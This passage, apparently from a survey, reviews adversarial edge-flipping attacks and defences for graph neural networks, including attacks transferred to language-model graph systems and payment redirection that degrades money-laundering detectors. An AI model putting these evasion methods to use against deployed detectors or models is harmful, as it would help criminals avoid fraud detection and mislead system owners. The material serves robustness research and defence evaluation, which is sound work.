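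This can be enough to change a prediction. Suppose that, with two classes, the scores of nodes 1 and 2 each favour the correct class by 1, while those of node 3 favour the wrong class by 4. Node 1's logit margin is $4/7 + 2/7 - 4/7 = 2/7$ before the attack and $8/13 + 2/13 - 12/13 = -2/13$ after it, so the model misclassifies node 1.

The formula printed in Geisler and colleagues' paper omits the factor $-(1-\alpha)$ in front of $v$. For this example it would give $(1/2,\, 1/2,\, 0)$, so adding an edge to node 3 would reduce that node's score to zero. The mistake is probably only in the text. Geisler and colleagues recomputed the PageRank scores on the altered graph after each attack, and the margin usually barely changed, which would be unlikely if their code had used the printed formula.

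### Cost per epoch

A single target has one possible incoming edge from each other node, so even on Papers100M, storing all the flip probabilities would take just 0.44 GB. The attack still needs a block because calculating $v\Pi$ uses a separate PageRank row for each candidate neighbour. With full rows and a block of $b$ candidates, the calculation would involve about $b \cdot n$ numbers, or 278 billion for a block of 2,500.

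Geisler and colleagues use PPRGo's shortened rows, which have at most $k$ entries each. The work is then of order $b \cdot k$ and no longer depends on the number of nodes $n$, provided that the target has few existing neighbours compared with $b$. With $k = 32$, a block of 2,500 involves at most 80,000 numbers. If the entries were spread at random over the network, the expected number of different nodes among them would be

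$$n\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)^b\right]$$

For Papers100M this number is about 79,970, because rows from such a large network would rarely overlap. It would still be no more than 80,000 for a network ten times as large. Geisler and colleagues found slightly fewer nodes in practice, probably because many rows have fewer than $k$ entries.

They measured the following costs for attacks on an undefended PPRGo:

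| Network | Block size | Peak memory | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 10,000 | 0.12 GB | 0.52 s |
| Citeseer | 10,000 | 0.14 GB | 0.47 s |
| Products | 20,000 | 6.07 GB | 3.26 s |
| Papers100M | 2,500 | 2.81 GB | 14.82 s |

The times include preparation and post-processing. Elsewhere, Geisler and colleagues report less than 10 seconds per epoch on Papers100M. They found 30 epochs sufficient on the two large networks, so attacking one paper takes about seven minutes at the slower rate. The attack fits easily on an 11 GB card.

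These measurements do not follow $b \cdot k$ closely. An epoch takes more than four times as long on Papers100M as on Products, although the block is only an eighth of the size. The 80,000 numbers would fill about 0.3 MB, so nearly all of the 2.81 GB must be used for something else. The $b \cdot k$ estimate also leaves out the PageRank rows. The candidates can come from anywhere in the network, so the attacker must either compute the rows of all 111 million papers in advance or compute up to 2,500 new ones in each epoch. Storing 32 scores for every paper would take about 71 GB at 20 bytes per score, and they would have to be kept outside the graphics card.

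In 30 epochs the attack searches at most 75,000 possible neighbours, or 0.07% of the papers, yet it succeeds against most targets when the model has no defence. This fits the idea that many candidate edges are nearly interchangeable.

### One target, its own edges and one type of model

The update gives the new PageRank row of a single node. At seven minutes per target, attacking each of the 1.5 million labelled papers separately would take about 21 years on one card, and the attacks would not share a budget. A global attack would need the new rows of many nodes at once. Geisler and colleagues knew of no efficient way to compute those rows that allows backpropagation, and inverting the matrix would again require $n^2$ memory.

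The attacker can change only the edges through which the target receives class scores. This excludes influencer attacks, which work through other nodes. Influencer attacks are usually weaker, but a real attacker may not control the target's own edges.

In an undirected network, each flip would also change the other node's row, so a block of 2,500 candidates could change 2,501 rows. Geisler and colleagues treat Products as a directed network in this attack, so a product can receive scores from a new neighbour without sending any back. Real co-purchases link both products, so an attacker who faked them would change both rows.

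The method also depends on PPRGo taking its weights from a single PageRank row. Soft Median PPRGo, a version designed to resist attacks, uses the same row, so the method works on it too. But a single new row does not determine a GCN's prediction, because a GCN passes messages through several layers and weights each edge by the degrees of both its ends.

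## Extending the method to training-time attacks and other models

Geisler and colleagues built PR-BCD for evasion attacks, where a single run of the model yields the gradient. In a poisoning attack, the attacker has to follow the effect of each edge flip through training. PR-BCD also assumes that the loss changes smoothly with every edge weight, which is not true for some newer models. Others take too much computation to run hundreds of times.

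### Differentiating through training

Metattack computes the gradient of the loss after training, but it flips one edge at a time and has little chance to revise its earlier choices. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* combines the same meta-gradient with the PGD attack, under the name Meta-PGD. Each step is

$$P_t = \Pi_\Delta\Big(P_{t-1} + \alpha_t \nabla_P\, \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta(P)}(A \oplus P, X)\big)\Big|_{P = P_{t-1}}\Big)$$

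where $\theta(P)$ stands for the weights that training produces on the graph with flip probabilities $P$. The attacker trains a model on the graph with its fractional edges, measures the loss, backpropagates through all the training steps to the flip probabilities, and projects these onto the budget. At the end the attacker samples 100 graphs within the budget and keeps the most damaging one. Meta-PGD was slightly more successful than Metattack overall, though not against every model. Starting from all zeros sometimes caused convergence problems, which the researchers avoided by starting from flips found against another model.

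Using PR-BCD's block avoids storing the full table of $n^2$ values, but the attacker must still backpropagate through training. This normally requires keeping the node vectors from every training step, so memory grows in proportion to the number of steps. On arXiv, one layer with 64 numbers per paper takes 43 MB per step, or 4.3 GB over 100 steps. The attacker can save most of this memory by checkpointing, which here means storing only the weights after each step and recomputing the rest.

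The remaining issue is running time. Geisler and colleagues' evasion attack on the arXiv graph takes about 13 minutes for 500 epochs at their slower rate. With 100 training steps in every epoch, it would take more than 21 hours, not counting the extra work of backpropagating through training.

For arXiv, the Meta-PGD paper therefore computed flips with an evasion attack and trained a new model on the altered graph. This shortcut ignores how the flips affect training, and its success can depend on the random initial weights. Attacking several separately trained models, with one chosen at random in each step, reduces that dependence. The paper also suggests unrolling only a few training steps, since Zügner and Günnemann had found that Metattack needs very few to be effective.

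### One budget for training and testing

Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann (2023), in *Poisoning × Evasion*, ran the poisoning attack with PR-BCD's blocks and combined it with evasion. In their "symbiotic" attack, the attacker can change the graph both before and after training but has one budget for both. The attacker knows the model's architecture, and so can train surrogates, but can only query the finished model. The problem is

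$$\max_{\hat A}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta(\hat A)}(A^*, X)\big) \quad\text{with}\quad A^* = \arg\max_{\tilde A}\, \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta(\hat A)}(\tilde A, X)\big)$$

where $\hat A$ is the graph used for training and $A^*$ is the graph after a further evasion attack on it.

In the simpler, sequential version, the attacker uses half of the budget to poison the graph, waits for the model to train, and uses the other half for evasion. In the joint version, the attacker runs a short evasion attack inside every poisoning step and computes the poisoning loss on the result. This lets the attacker favour poisoning flips that make the model easier to evade later.

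Erdogan and colleagues used a budget of 5% of the edges, 20 labelled nodes per class and a test set of 10% of the nodes. The table gives some of the accuracies, averaged over ten runs, using the better of the two symbiotic versions. GAT is a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. In the inductive test, the test nodes join the graph only after training.

| Model and network | No attack | Evasion | Poisoning | Symbiotic |
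|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, CiteSeer | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| GCN, Cora | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| GCN, Cora (inductive) | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| GCN, PubMed | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| GAT, Cora | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| GAT, PubMed | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

The GCN's accuracy of 3% on PubMed is far below the 33% expected from guessing among three classes, so the attack makes the model systematically wrong. Erdogan and colleagues attribute this to the small share of labelled nodes, only 60 of PubMed's 19,717. If the budget counts each edge once, it allows 2,216 flips, or 37 per labelled node, compared with about two on Cora and CiteSeer. That is enough for an attacker to connect every labelled node to many misleading neighbours.

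The budget is also large for an evasion attack. It allows about one flip per test node on all three networks, whereas Geisler and colleagues used 798 flips for some 2,500 test nodes on Cora ML. The accuracies from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

Against the GAT on Cora, plain evasion did more damage than the symbiotic attack. This result reflects the equal split of the budget between poisoning and evasion rather than a weakness of the combined threat, since an attacker free to choose the split could put the whole budget into evasion. The joint version was stronger than the sequential one in more cases, but the difference was often within one standard error. Running the inner evasion attack for longer did not help, which is surprising if poisoning prepares the model for evasion.

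Very small blocks weakened the attacks, and enlarging the blocks helped little once they covered much of the table. The results show that block sampling works for poisoning, but dense attacks can already handle PubMed, the largest network in these experiments, so block sampling was not tested at the scale Geisler and colleagues designed it for.

*Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) found that poisoning attacks based on meta-gradients mainly flip edges around training nodes, and traced this to a bias in the meta-gradient. Its alternative, Metacon, considers edges throughout the graph. One version of Metacon needs 4.1 times as much computation per flip as Metattack, and another needs 1.1 times as much.

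Sampling random blocks does not prevent the attack from concentrating on training nodes. Only 0.6% of PubMed's node pairs include one of the 60 labelled nodes, but a block of a million pairs would still contain about 6,000 such pairs, more than the whole budget.

*Attack by Unlearning* (2026) narrows the search by location instead of at random. It studies attacks that exploit unlearning, the removal of data from a trained model, in which the attacker adds new nodes to the graph. Candidate edges link these nodes only to nodes within $k$ steps of a target, and never to one another. This restriction is sensible because an added node can influence a target only through a short path. However, a target near a node with very many neighbours could still have a huge candidate set, which was also the problem with SGA.

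### Giving graph transformers a gradient

In a graph transformer, every node can collect information from every other node in a single layer, whether or not they share an edge. The model computes an attention weight for each pair of nodes and uses these weights to sum the information each node collects. Information about the edges often enters through positional encodings, which are numbers that describe a node's place in the graph.

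Many of these encodings have no value for a fractional edge. The Graphormer model, for example, learns one vector for each possible degree and one number for each shortest-path distance. If a flip probability of 0.3 raises a node's degree from 3 to 3.3, Graphormer has no vector for the new degree, so PR-BCD gets no gradient.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) replaced such components with continuous relaxations, smooth substitutes that the attacker uses only during the search. They required the relaxed model to match the original on every ordinary graph, to change continuously between graphs, and to take little extra time and memory.

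They interpolate between Graphormer's degree vectors, so a degree of 3.3 gets 70% of the vector for 3 and 30% of the vector for 4. For distances, they give an edge of weight $w$ a length of $1/w$ and interpolate in the same way. In the chain A–B–C–D–E, A and E are four steps apart. Adding an edge between them with weight 0.3 shortens the distance to 3.33. With weight 0.2, the edge has length 5, so the distance stays at 4. Until its weight exceeds 0.25, the edge gets a gradient only from the degree vectors, because it doesn't change the distance.

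In transformer attention layers that cover only neighbours, the relaxation adds $\log p$ to a pair's attention score $s$, where $p$ is the probability that the edge exists. Since $e^{s + \log p} = p\,e^{s}$, an edge with probability 0.3 counts 30% as much as a full edge before the weights are normalised.

The hardest encodings use eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the edges and degrees. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, and when two eigenvalues coincide, a tiny change to one edge can produce completely different eigenvectors. Foth and colleagues avoid differentiating through this calculation by using a first-order approximation. For the eigenvalues it is

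$$\delta\lambda_i \approx u_i^\top\, \delta L\, u_i$$

where $\delta L$ is the change in the Laplacian and $u_i$ is the original eigenvector, chosen with care if its eigenvalue is repeated. A similar formula covers the eigenvectors. GRIT, another transformer, needs no such substitute because its encodings are random-walk probabilities, which already change smoothly with the edges.

Foth and colleagues also attacked fake-news detectors, which classify a whole graph at once. Each graph is a tree of users who retweeted a story, and the attacker adds retweets by real users from other trees. An added user may be only partly connected during the search, so the attack estimates the probability that user $i$ belongs to the tree:

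$$p_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \tilde A_{ij}\, p_j)$$

A user with possible edges of weight 0.5 and 0.2 to two existing members has a probability of $1 - 0.5 \cdot 0.8 = 0.6$ of being connected to at least one of them. The model scales that user's contribution accordingly.

The table gives percentage accuracy for two of these fake-news datasets, politifact and gossipcop, with a budget of 10%. It also includes CLUSTER, a set of artificial graphs whose nodes the model sorts into six groups, with a budget of 1%. SAN is a transformer with Laplacian encodings.

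| Model and dataset | No attack | Random baseline | PR-BCD with relaxations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, CLUSTER | 79.0 | 69.1 | 44.1 |
| SAN, CLUSTER | 76.1 | 65.7 | 54.0 |
| GRIT, politifact | 98.0 | 76.0 | 34.5 |
| Graphormer, gossipcop | 98.0 | 61.5 | 38.0 |
| SAN, gossipcop | 98.0 | 87.5 | 91.5 |

The relaxations give useful gradients in most cases. Using several at once was not reliably better than using one, and for the fake-news graphs the user probabilities alone were usually enough. At small budgets, the transformers were more robust on CLUSTER than message-passing GNNs, but on the fake-news graphs some were considerably less robust than a GCN.

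SAN appears surprisingly robust on the fake-news graphs, but at least part of this must come from a poor attack. On gossipcop, random changes damaged SAN more than PR-BCD did, and on a set of Reddit discussions, flips computed on a GCN worked better than attacking SAN directly.

These graphs are also tiny, averaging between 24 and 131 nodes. PR-BCD avoids building a table of all node pairs, but most graph transformers compute one in every layer. Foth and colleagues had to limit the block to 1,000 pairs in the fake-news attacks because each candidate edge can bring in another user. A tree of 58 users could grow to 1,058 during the search, which would raise the number of attention weights from about 3,400 to 1.1 million.

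### Language models that read graphs

A large language model poses a different problem, because running it hundreds of times for one attack takes a lot of compute. *TrustGLM* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested three systems that combine a language model with a graph. LLaGA turns a sample of the nodes around the target into a sequence for the language model. GraphPrompter and GraphTranslator first encode the target's surroundings with a GNN.

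Zhang and colleagues ran PR-BCD on a surrogate GCN and then gave the altered graph to each system. The table shows each system's percentage accuracy before and after the global version of the attack. For Products, they used a 54,025-node part of the full network, which has 2.4 million nodes.

| Network | LLaGA | GraphPrompter | GraphTranslator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.8 → 74.9 | 67.7 → 64.9 | 24.5 → 19.0 |
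| PubMed | 89.0 → 81.9 | 94.4 → 94.3 | 64.1 → 57.9 |
| Products (part) | 73.1 → 63.5 | 80.0 → 79.2 | 24.6 → 18.6 |
| arXiv | 73.2 → 45.7 | 72.7 → 70.8 | 15.4 → 15.5 |

LLaGA lost 27.5 percentage points on arXiv, while GraphPrompter lost less than three on every network. GraphPrompter may make little use of the edges. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a few words in the papers' texts instead, its accuracy on Cora fell to 41.5%. GraphTranslator's results are weak evidence of its robustness or fragility on three of the networks, since it misclassified most nodes before any attack.

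Nettack, also computed on a surrogate, did more damage to LLaGA than the local version of PR-BCD on all three networks where Zhang and colleagues ran both. On the Products subset, Nettack lowered accuracy to 30.2%, compared with 62.4% for PR-BCD. PR-BCD may do less damage because it fits its flips more closely to the surrogate, so less of their effect carries over to LLaGA. These figures do not measure how well the systems would withstand an attack on the language model itself, which could do more harm.

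### Networks with parallel edges

Pairs of bank accounts often exchange many payments, each with its own amount and date. A network that keeps these payments as separate edges is a multigraph. The adjacency matrix has only one entry for each pair of accounts, so an attacker cannot use it to change one payment without changing the others. In the money-laundering data used in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, over 91% of transactions are between pairs of accounts with several payments.

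The study, from October 2026, replaces the adjacency matrix with an incidence matrix, which has a row for each account and a column for each transaction. A column contains −1 for the sender, 1 for the receiver and 0 for every other account. Two payments from A to B have identical columns, and the attacker can alter either one. The attacker may redirect a payment to a new receiver but cannot add or remove payments or change the sender.

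This requires two kinds of variable. The first, $p_j$, is the probability of redirecting transaction $j$, and the second, $Q_{ji}$, is the probability that transaction $j$, if redirected, goes to account $i$. During the search, the original receiver's entry is $1 - p_j$ and every other candidate's is $p_j Q_{ji}$. Suppose A pays B, with $p_j = 0.4$, and the candidates C and D have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The entries are then 0.6 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.1 for D, so the full payment is split among three accounts.

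With $m$ transactions and $n$ accounts, the full problem has about $m \cdot n$ variables. The smallest of the money-laundering networks has 5.1 million transactions and 515,000 accounts, which gives 2.6 trillion. The attack therefore samples a block in two directions, choosing some transactions and, for each of them, some candidate receivers. An epoch then runs much like one of PR-BCD:

1. Compute the loss and update both the redirection probabilities and the scores of the candidate receivers.
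2. Project the redirection probabilities onto the budget. The receivers need no projection, because a softmax makes their probabilities sum to one.
3. If at least half of the redirection probabilities are above zero, replace the half of the transactions with the lowest ones, along with their candidates.

After the last epoch, the attacker repeatedly samples which payments to redirect and where to, and keeps the most damaging result.

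The researchers first tested the attack on artificial networks of 8,192 accounts, where a GNN had to find 11 patterns typical of money laundering. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which suits rare classes better than accuracy does. Redirecting 10% of the payments lowered the average PR-AUC from 99% to 80%. Detection of cycles of five or six payments fell from nearly perfect to below 60%. Models trained on attacked graphs kept a PR-AUC of about 88% under the same attack.

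On the larger networks, a more realistic attacker could redirect only illicit payments, and only to other accounts involved in laundering. Redirecting half of these payments lowered the PR-AUC by up to a fifth, but redirecting 5% or less lowered it by under 5%. Random redirection did much less damage. Training on attacked graphs reduced the drop in PR-AUC to about what random redirection caused, even with half of the illicit payments redirected. The effect also varied between models and datasets. A second GNN lost about 3% on one network and 24% on another.

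Limiting the attacker to plausible changes made the search small enough to do in full, so this experiment did not need random blocks. On one of the two networks, the attacker had 1,611 illicit payments and 6,357 possible receivers, or about 10 million combinations, and the block held all of them.

The sampling matters when the attacker can redirect any payment to any account. In that setting, the attack lowered the PR-AUC by 39% to 70%, depending on the network, when it redirected 10% of the payments. But random redirection lowered the PR-AUC by 19% to 64%, and came within six percentage points of the optimised attack on the two largest networks, which have two million accounts each.

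Random changes may already do most of the possible damage there. The search may also cover too few candidates, since each payment in a block has only 512 possible receivers, or 0.025% of the accounts. The loss is a third possible cause, because the researchers used the tanh margin for the realistic attacker but cross-entropy, which can waste a shared budget, for this one.

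## Defended models and attacks tailored to them

The money-laundering detectors trained on attacked networks withstood further attacks better than the originals. The significance of such a result depends on how the attacker chose the changes. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes edge flips on one model, usually a plain GCN, and applies them to another. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises the flips against the defended model itself, including its defences.

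Suppose a defence deletes every citation between papers with no words in common. Edge flips computed on a GCN often join such papers, so the defence removes most of them and accuracy hardly falls. An attacker who knows the rule adds citations only between papers that share a word, and the defence keeps all of these. The accuracy under the flips transferred from the GCN would therefore be a very loose upper bound on the accuracy under the worst attack.

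Flips computed on one undefended model also work less well on another. SGA computes its flips on a simplified graph convolution. Geisler and colleagues tested it on arXiv with a budget of a quarter of the target's degree, and it fooled the simplified model on 83% of targets but a GCN on only 58%. With the same budget, PR-BCD, which they ran directly on each model, fooled the simplified model on 91% of targets and the GCN on 92%.

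Transfer tests are still useful because a real attacker rarely knows everything about a model. But a good result shows only that the defence stops flips computed for a different model.

### The Soft Median

Geisler and colleagues wanted a defence that could run on the same large networks as their attacks. A GCN layer adds up the vectors of a node's neighbours, so one extreme neighbour can pull the sum a long way. The Soft Median replaces this sum with an average that gives outliers less weight:

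$$\sum_{v=1}^{m} s_v x_v \quad\text{with}\quad s_v = \frac{\exp\big(-\|x_v - \bar x\| / (T\sqrt d)\big)}{\sum_{u=1}^{m} \exp\big(-\|x_u - \bar x\| / (T\sqrt d)\big)}$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are the $d$-dimensional vectors that the node receives, and $\bar x$ is their median, taken separately in each dimension. The temperature $T$ controls how much the average downweights outliers. As $T$ approaches zero, the vector closest to the median gets all the weight, and as $T$ grows very large, the result approaches the ordinary mean. For weighted edges, the model multiplies each $s_v$ by the edge weight and rescales.

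Suppose a node receives the numbers 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and an attacker adds a neighbour that sends 10. The mean jumps from 1.05 to 2.84, while the Soft Median with $T = 0.5$ moves from 1.05 to 1.06. The attacker does better with a less extreme neighbour that sends 2, which moves the Soft Median to 1.10, more than five times as far as the neighbour that sends 10.

Geisler and colleagues proved that the Soft Median has the best possible breakdown point, which is the smallest fraction of the inputs an attacker must control to push the output arbitrarily far. For the mean of $m$ inputs it is $1/m$, since one extreme input is enough. For the Soft Median it is

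$$\frac{1}{m}\left\lfloor \frac{m+1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

or three inputs out of five, and it approaches one half as $m$ grows. The proof starts from the fact that the median stays within the range of the honest inputs, in every dimension, as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of them. If the attacker moves an input further and further from that median, its weight shrinks exponentially while its size grows only linearly, so its contribution vanishes.

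The theorem rules out an unlimited shift, but even a small shift may push a node across the decision boundary. Geisler and colleagues warn that the breakdown point does not prove adversarial robustness. In their PGD attack with a relative budget of 0.25, the Soft Median's output moved about 20% less than a GCN's weighted sum, which is a useful reduction but far smaller than the breakdown point might suggest.

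Two models use the Soft Median. Soft Median PPRGo applies it to the class scores that PPRGo would otherwise add up. Soft Median GDC first replaces the edges with personalized PageRank scores and keeps the 64 highest for each node, which gives the median more inputs. This replacement also weakens the link between the theorem and the edge budget, because one new edge can change several scores at once.

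An earlier defence, the Soft Medoid, has the same breakdown point as the Soft Median but computes the distance between every pair of inputs. For a node with 64 inputs, that is about 2,000 distances, compared with 64 for the Soft Median.

### What the transferred attacks missed

The table shows accuracy on Cora ML at a relative budget of 0.1. Geisler and colleagues computed all the flips on the plain GCN. Jaccard-GCN removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, RGCN represents nodes by probability distributions instead of fixed vectors, and SVD-GCN keeps only the main patterns of the adjacency matrix.

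| Model | No attack | GR-BCD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.827 | 0.622 | 0.645 |
| GDC without Soft Median | 0.842 | 0.677 | 0.674 |
| PPRGo | 0.826 | 0.726 | 0.700 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.818 | 0.664 | 0.667 |
| RGCN | 0.819 | 0.665 | 0.664 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.781 | 0.755 | 0.724 |
| Soft Median GDC | 0.824 | 0.765 | 0.752 |
| Soft Median PPRGo | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.770 |

Under PR-BCD, Soft Median GDC beat the GCN by 10.7 percentage points, but PPRGo, which has no defence, also beat the GCN by 5.5 points. Some of Soft Median GDC's advantage in this table may therefore come from being a different model from the one the attacker used.

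Geisler and colleagues also attacked Soft Median GDC directly. Adaptive PR-BCD lowered its accuracy to 0.690, which cut its lead over the GCN to 4.5 points. Adaptive GR-BCD lowered it only to 0.749, 1.6 points below the result of the transferred version. GR-BCD rarely undoes a flip, so it cannot easily correct early ones that the defence neutralises. Someone who tested the model only with GR-BCD would have concluded that knowing the defence hardly helps an attacker.

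The local attacks on PPRGo were adaptive, because both the PageRank update and the Soft Median have gradients. On Papers100M, with a budget of a quarter of the target's degree, PR-BCD succeeded against about 90% of targets in plain PPRGo and about 30% in the Soft Median version. On Products, with a budget of half the target's degree, the Soft Median reduced the success rate from 90% to 1%.

This is better evidence than the transferred results, and it comes from very large networks, but it may still overstate how robust the defence is. A candidate neighbour that looks like an outlier gets almost no weight, and so almost no gradient. The attack also samples only a small share of the possible neighbours. That was enough against the plain model, but useful neighbours could be much rarer against the Soft Median, because they must be different enough to mislead the model yet similar enough to keep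 their weight.

On arXiv and Products, the global attacks on the Soft Median were transferred from a GCN, so the Soft Median's good results there are comparable to the 0.752 on Cora ML, not to the 0.690.

### Seven defences under attack

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* sorted 49 published defences into categories and tested seven with adaptive attacks. The researchers chose the seven before running any experiments, mostly by citation count.

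| Defence | How it tries to resist |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features |
| SVD-GCN | Replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaner graph while it trains the model |
| GRAND | Hides random features and trains for consistent predictions |
| GNNGuard | Gives edges between dissimilar nodes less weight in every layer |
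| RGCN | Represents nodes by distributions and discounts uncertain features |
| Soft Median GDC | Discounts neighbours far from the median |

SVD-GCN shows how misleading a transferred attack can be. Its inventors had noticed that Nettack's flips mostly affect the fine detail of the adjacency matrix, which a low-rank approximation throws away. The gradient through this approximation is unstable, so a standard gradient attack also works poorly. The researchers replaced the approximation, during the search only, with a simpler formula that multiplies each flip by how much of it would survive:

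$$\text{LRA}(A + \delta A) \;\approx\; \text{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W$$

Here LRA is the low-rank approximation, $\delta A$ contains the flips, $W$ holds the survival weights, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The resulting attack mainly added edges to high-degree nodes. On Cora ML, it lowered SVD-GCN's accuracy below 24% with a budget of 2% of the edges, whereas the model had kept 72% under Geisler and colleagues' transferred PR-BCD with a budget of 10%. A first working version took about three days to develop, compared with half an hour for Jaccard-GCN.

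Other defences required different flips. Attacks on GNNGuard joined nodes with very similar features and deleted more edges than usual. Local attacks on the Soft Median also tended to use somewhat similar neighbours, as the example with the values 2 and 10 would predict. The researchers had to compute the Soft Median's distances for all nodes, instead of only the neighbours, to get a gradient for every candidate edge. They started the search from flips that worked on a GCN. Their attacks did more damage to the Soft Median than those of Geisler and colleagues, so even the adaptive figure of 0.690 was probably too favourable.

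For global attacks they measured robustness over a range of budgets:

$$\text{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\, db$$

where $c(b)$ is the accuracy left by the strongest attack with budget $b$, and $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier that ignores the edges. The integral stops at the budget $b_0$ where the two are equal, since a defender would then do better to discard the graph. For local attacks they used the area under the curve of targets still classified correctly.

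Adaptive attacks reduced these measures by 40% on average, which is not the same as a drop of 40 percentage points in accuracy. For example, if accuracy fell linearly as the budget grew, a 40% smaller area would mean that the model matched the edge-blind classifier's accuracy at a budget of 6% instead of 10%.

Almost half of the defences did worse than a well-tuned GCN, and most of the rest did about as well. GRAND and the Soft Median did better than the GCN in some settings. The researchers had tuned the defences to withstand adaptive attacks, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the weak results. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the GCN, because many people have worked on attacking it, so its measured robustness is probably closer to its true robustness than the defences' is to theirs.

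These experiments all used Cora ML and Citeseer because most of the defences could not handle much larger networks. For arXiv, the researchers built Cosine-GCN, a version of Jaccard-GCN for features that are not binary. It resisted flips computed on a GCN to some extent, but performed slightly worse than the GCN when they ran PR-BCD directly against it. PR-BCD can therefore expose a weak defence on a network of 169,000 nodes, but Cosine-GCN is a simple filter, so the result is little evidence of how stronger defences would fare at that size.

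### A benchmark that found almost no difference

Ngo and colleagues reached a different result in 2026. They tested two defended models, ElasticGNN and RobustGCN (the RGCN described above), and found only marginal differences between PR-BCD optimised on the defended model (the adaptive version) and PR-BCD with flips computed on a fixed GCN. The table gives the percentage of targets that RobustGCN misclassified after an evasion attack, with the adaptive version first. In the Squirrel and Chameleon graphs, neighbours often belong to different classes.

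| Network | One flip | Two flips | Five flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 27.7 / 32.4 | 49.3 / 58.0 | 62.9 / 64.9 |
| Citeseer | 24.3 / 23.9 | 40.8 / 42.7 | 58.7 / 58.3 |
| PubMed | 29.6 / 31.5 | 40.4 / 38.4 | 56.3 / 57.1 |
| Squirrel | 37.7 / 35.5 | 46.4 / 41.5 | 47.7 / 49.1 |
| Chameleon | 31.3 / 28.9 | 33.1 / 33.3 | 37.5 / 38.7 |

The adaptive attack did worse than the transferred attack in nine of the fifteen cases. An attacker who knows the defended model can always reuse the transferred flips, so the best adaptive attack must be at least as strong as the transferred one. The gap of nearly nine points on Cora with two flips is probably too large to be chance, and it suggests that the search against RobustGCN missed flips that the search against a GCN had found.

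The earlier study could not get such a result, because its researchers kept the strongest of many attempts for each budget and included flips transferred from other models. They also rewrote the parts of each defence that blocked the gradient. Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD on the defended model without this kind of tailoring. Their benchmark covered attackers who do not know the defence and excluded attacks designed to get around a defence's core mechanism.

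The choice of models also matters. RGCN had lost almost as much accuracy as a plain GCN under Geisler and colleagues' transferred attack, so it offered little protection for an adaptive attack to remove. GNNGuard was the most effective defence in the benchmark, misclassifying only about 5% of targets after one flip, but Ngo and colleagues did not include it in the adaptive comparison. It was also one of the models that had required an unusual set of flips in the earlier study.

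Their PR-BCD may also have run below full strength. On arXiv, flips computed on one GCN should transfer well to another, yet PR-BCD fooled a GCN on only 23% of targets with one flip, compared with 37% for SGA. Geisler and colleagues had found PR-BCD clearly stronger than SGA on the same network. The two studies chose their targets and budgets differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but if the search was weak, the results understate the benefit of knowing the model.

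The benchmark therefore shows reasonably well what an outsider with standard tools can do to these two models. It is weak evidence against adaptive testing, because its adaptive attack sometimes did worse than a transferred one.

### Training on attacked graphs

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training process. The model learns weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even after the attacker has changed the graph:

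$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\tilde A \,:\; \|\tilde A - A\|_0 \le \Delta} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\tilde A, X)\big)$$

In each step of adversarial training, a short attack searches for harmful flips against the current weights, and the model then updates its weights on the altered graph. The next attack targets the new weights, so the model cannot simply learn to resist one fixed set of flips. PR-BCD makes it possible to run the inner attack on large networks, but 500 training steps with 20 attack epochs each would still take more than four hours on arXiv, at 1.55 seconds per attack epoch. Geisler and colleagues left adversarial training for later work because of this overhead. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* also excluded it, so the 40% figure does not cover it.

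Gosch and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, pointed out a flaw in how researchers had tested such models. In the usual experiment on a citation network, the training graph includes the test papers and their citations, but not their labels. A model can then appear robust by memorising its prediction for each paper on the clean graph.

A model that trained normally, stored its prediction for every paper, and then returned those predictions regardless of the edges would lose no accuracy to evasion attacks, but it would be useless for new papers. A real GNN has no such list, but a paper's words can identify it. Cora ML has 2,879 word features for 2,810 papers, which may be enough for a flexible model to learn an answer for almost every paper from its words alone.

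An adaptive attack does not reveal that a model has memorised its answers, because those answers do not depend on the edges. Adding the test papers to the graph only after training avoids this problem, because the model then has no memorised predictions for them and must use the edges it is given.

A defence can also become immune to edge attacks by ignoring the graph. On Chameleon, Ngo and colleagues found that GNNGuard removed every existing edge, and none of the attacks then changed any prediction. It therefore helps to compare the defence's accuracy with that of an edge-blind classifier, as the RAUC does.

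### Large-network tests in 2026

Few defences have been tested on a graph larger than PubMed. In Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, only the undefended GCN and GraphSAGE models completed the arXiv experiments within the 120-hour limit.

In September 2026, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, proposed KCES, which removes suspicious edges before the model trains. It is based on a quantity they call graph kernel complexity:

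$$\text{GKC} = \frac{2\, y^\top H^{-1} y}{N}$$

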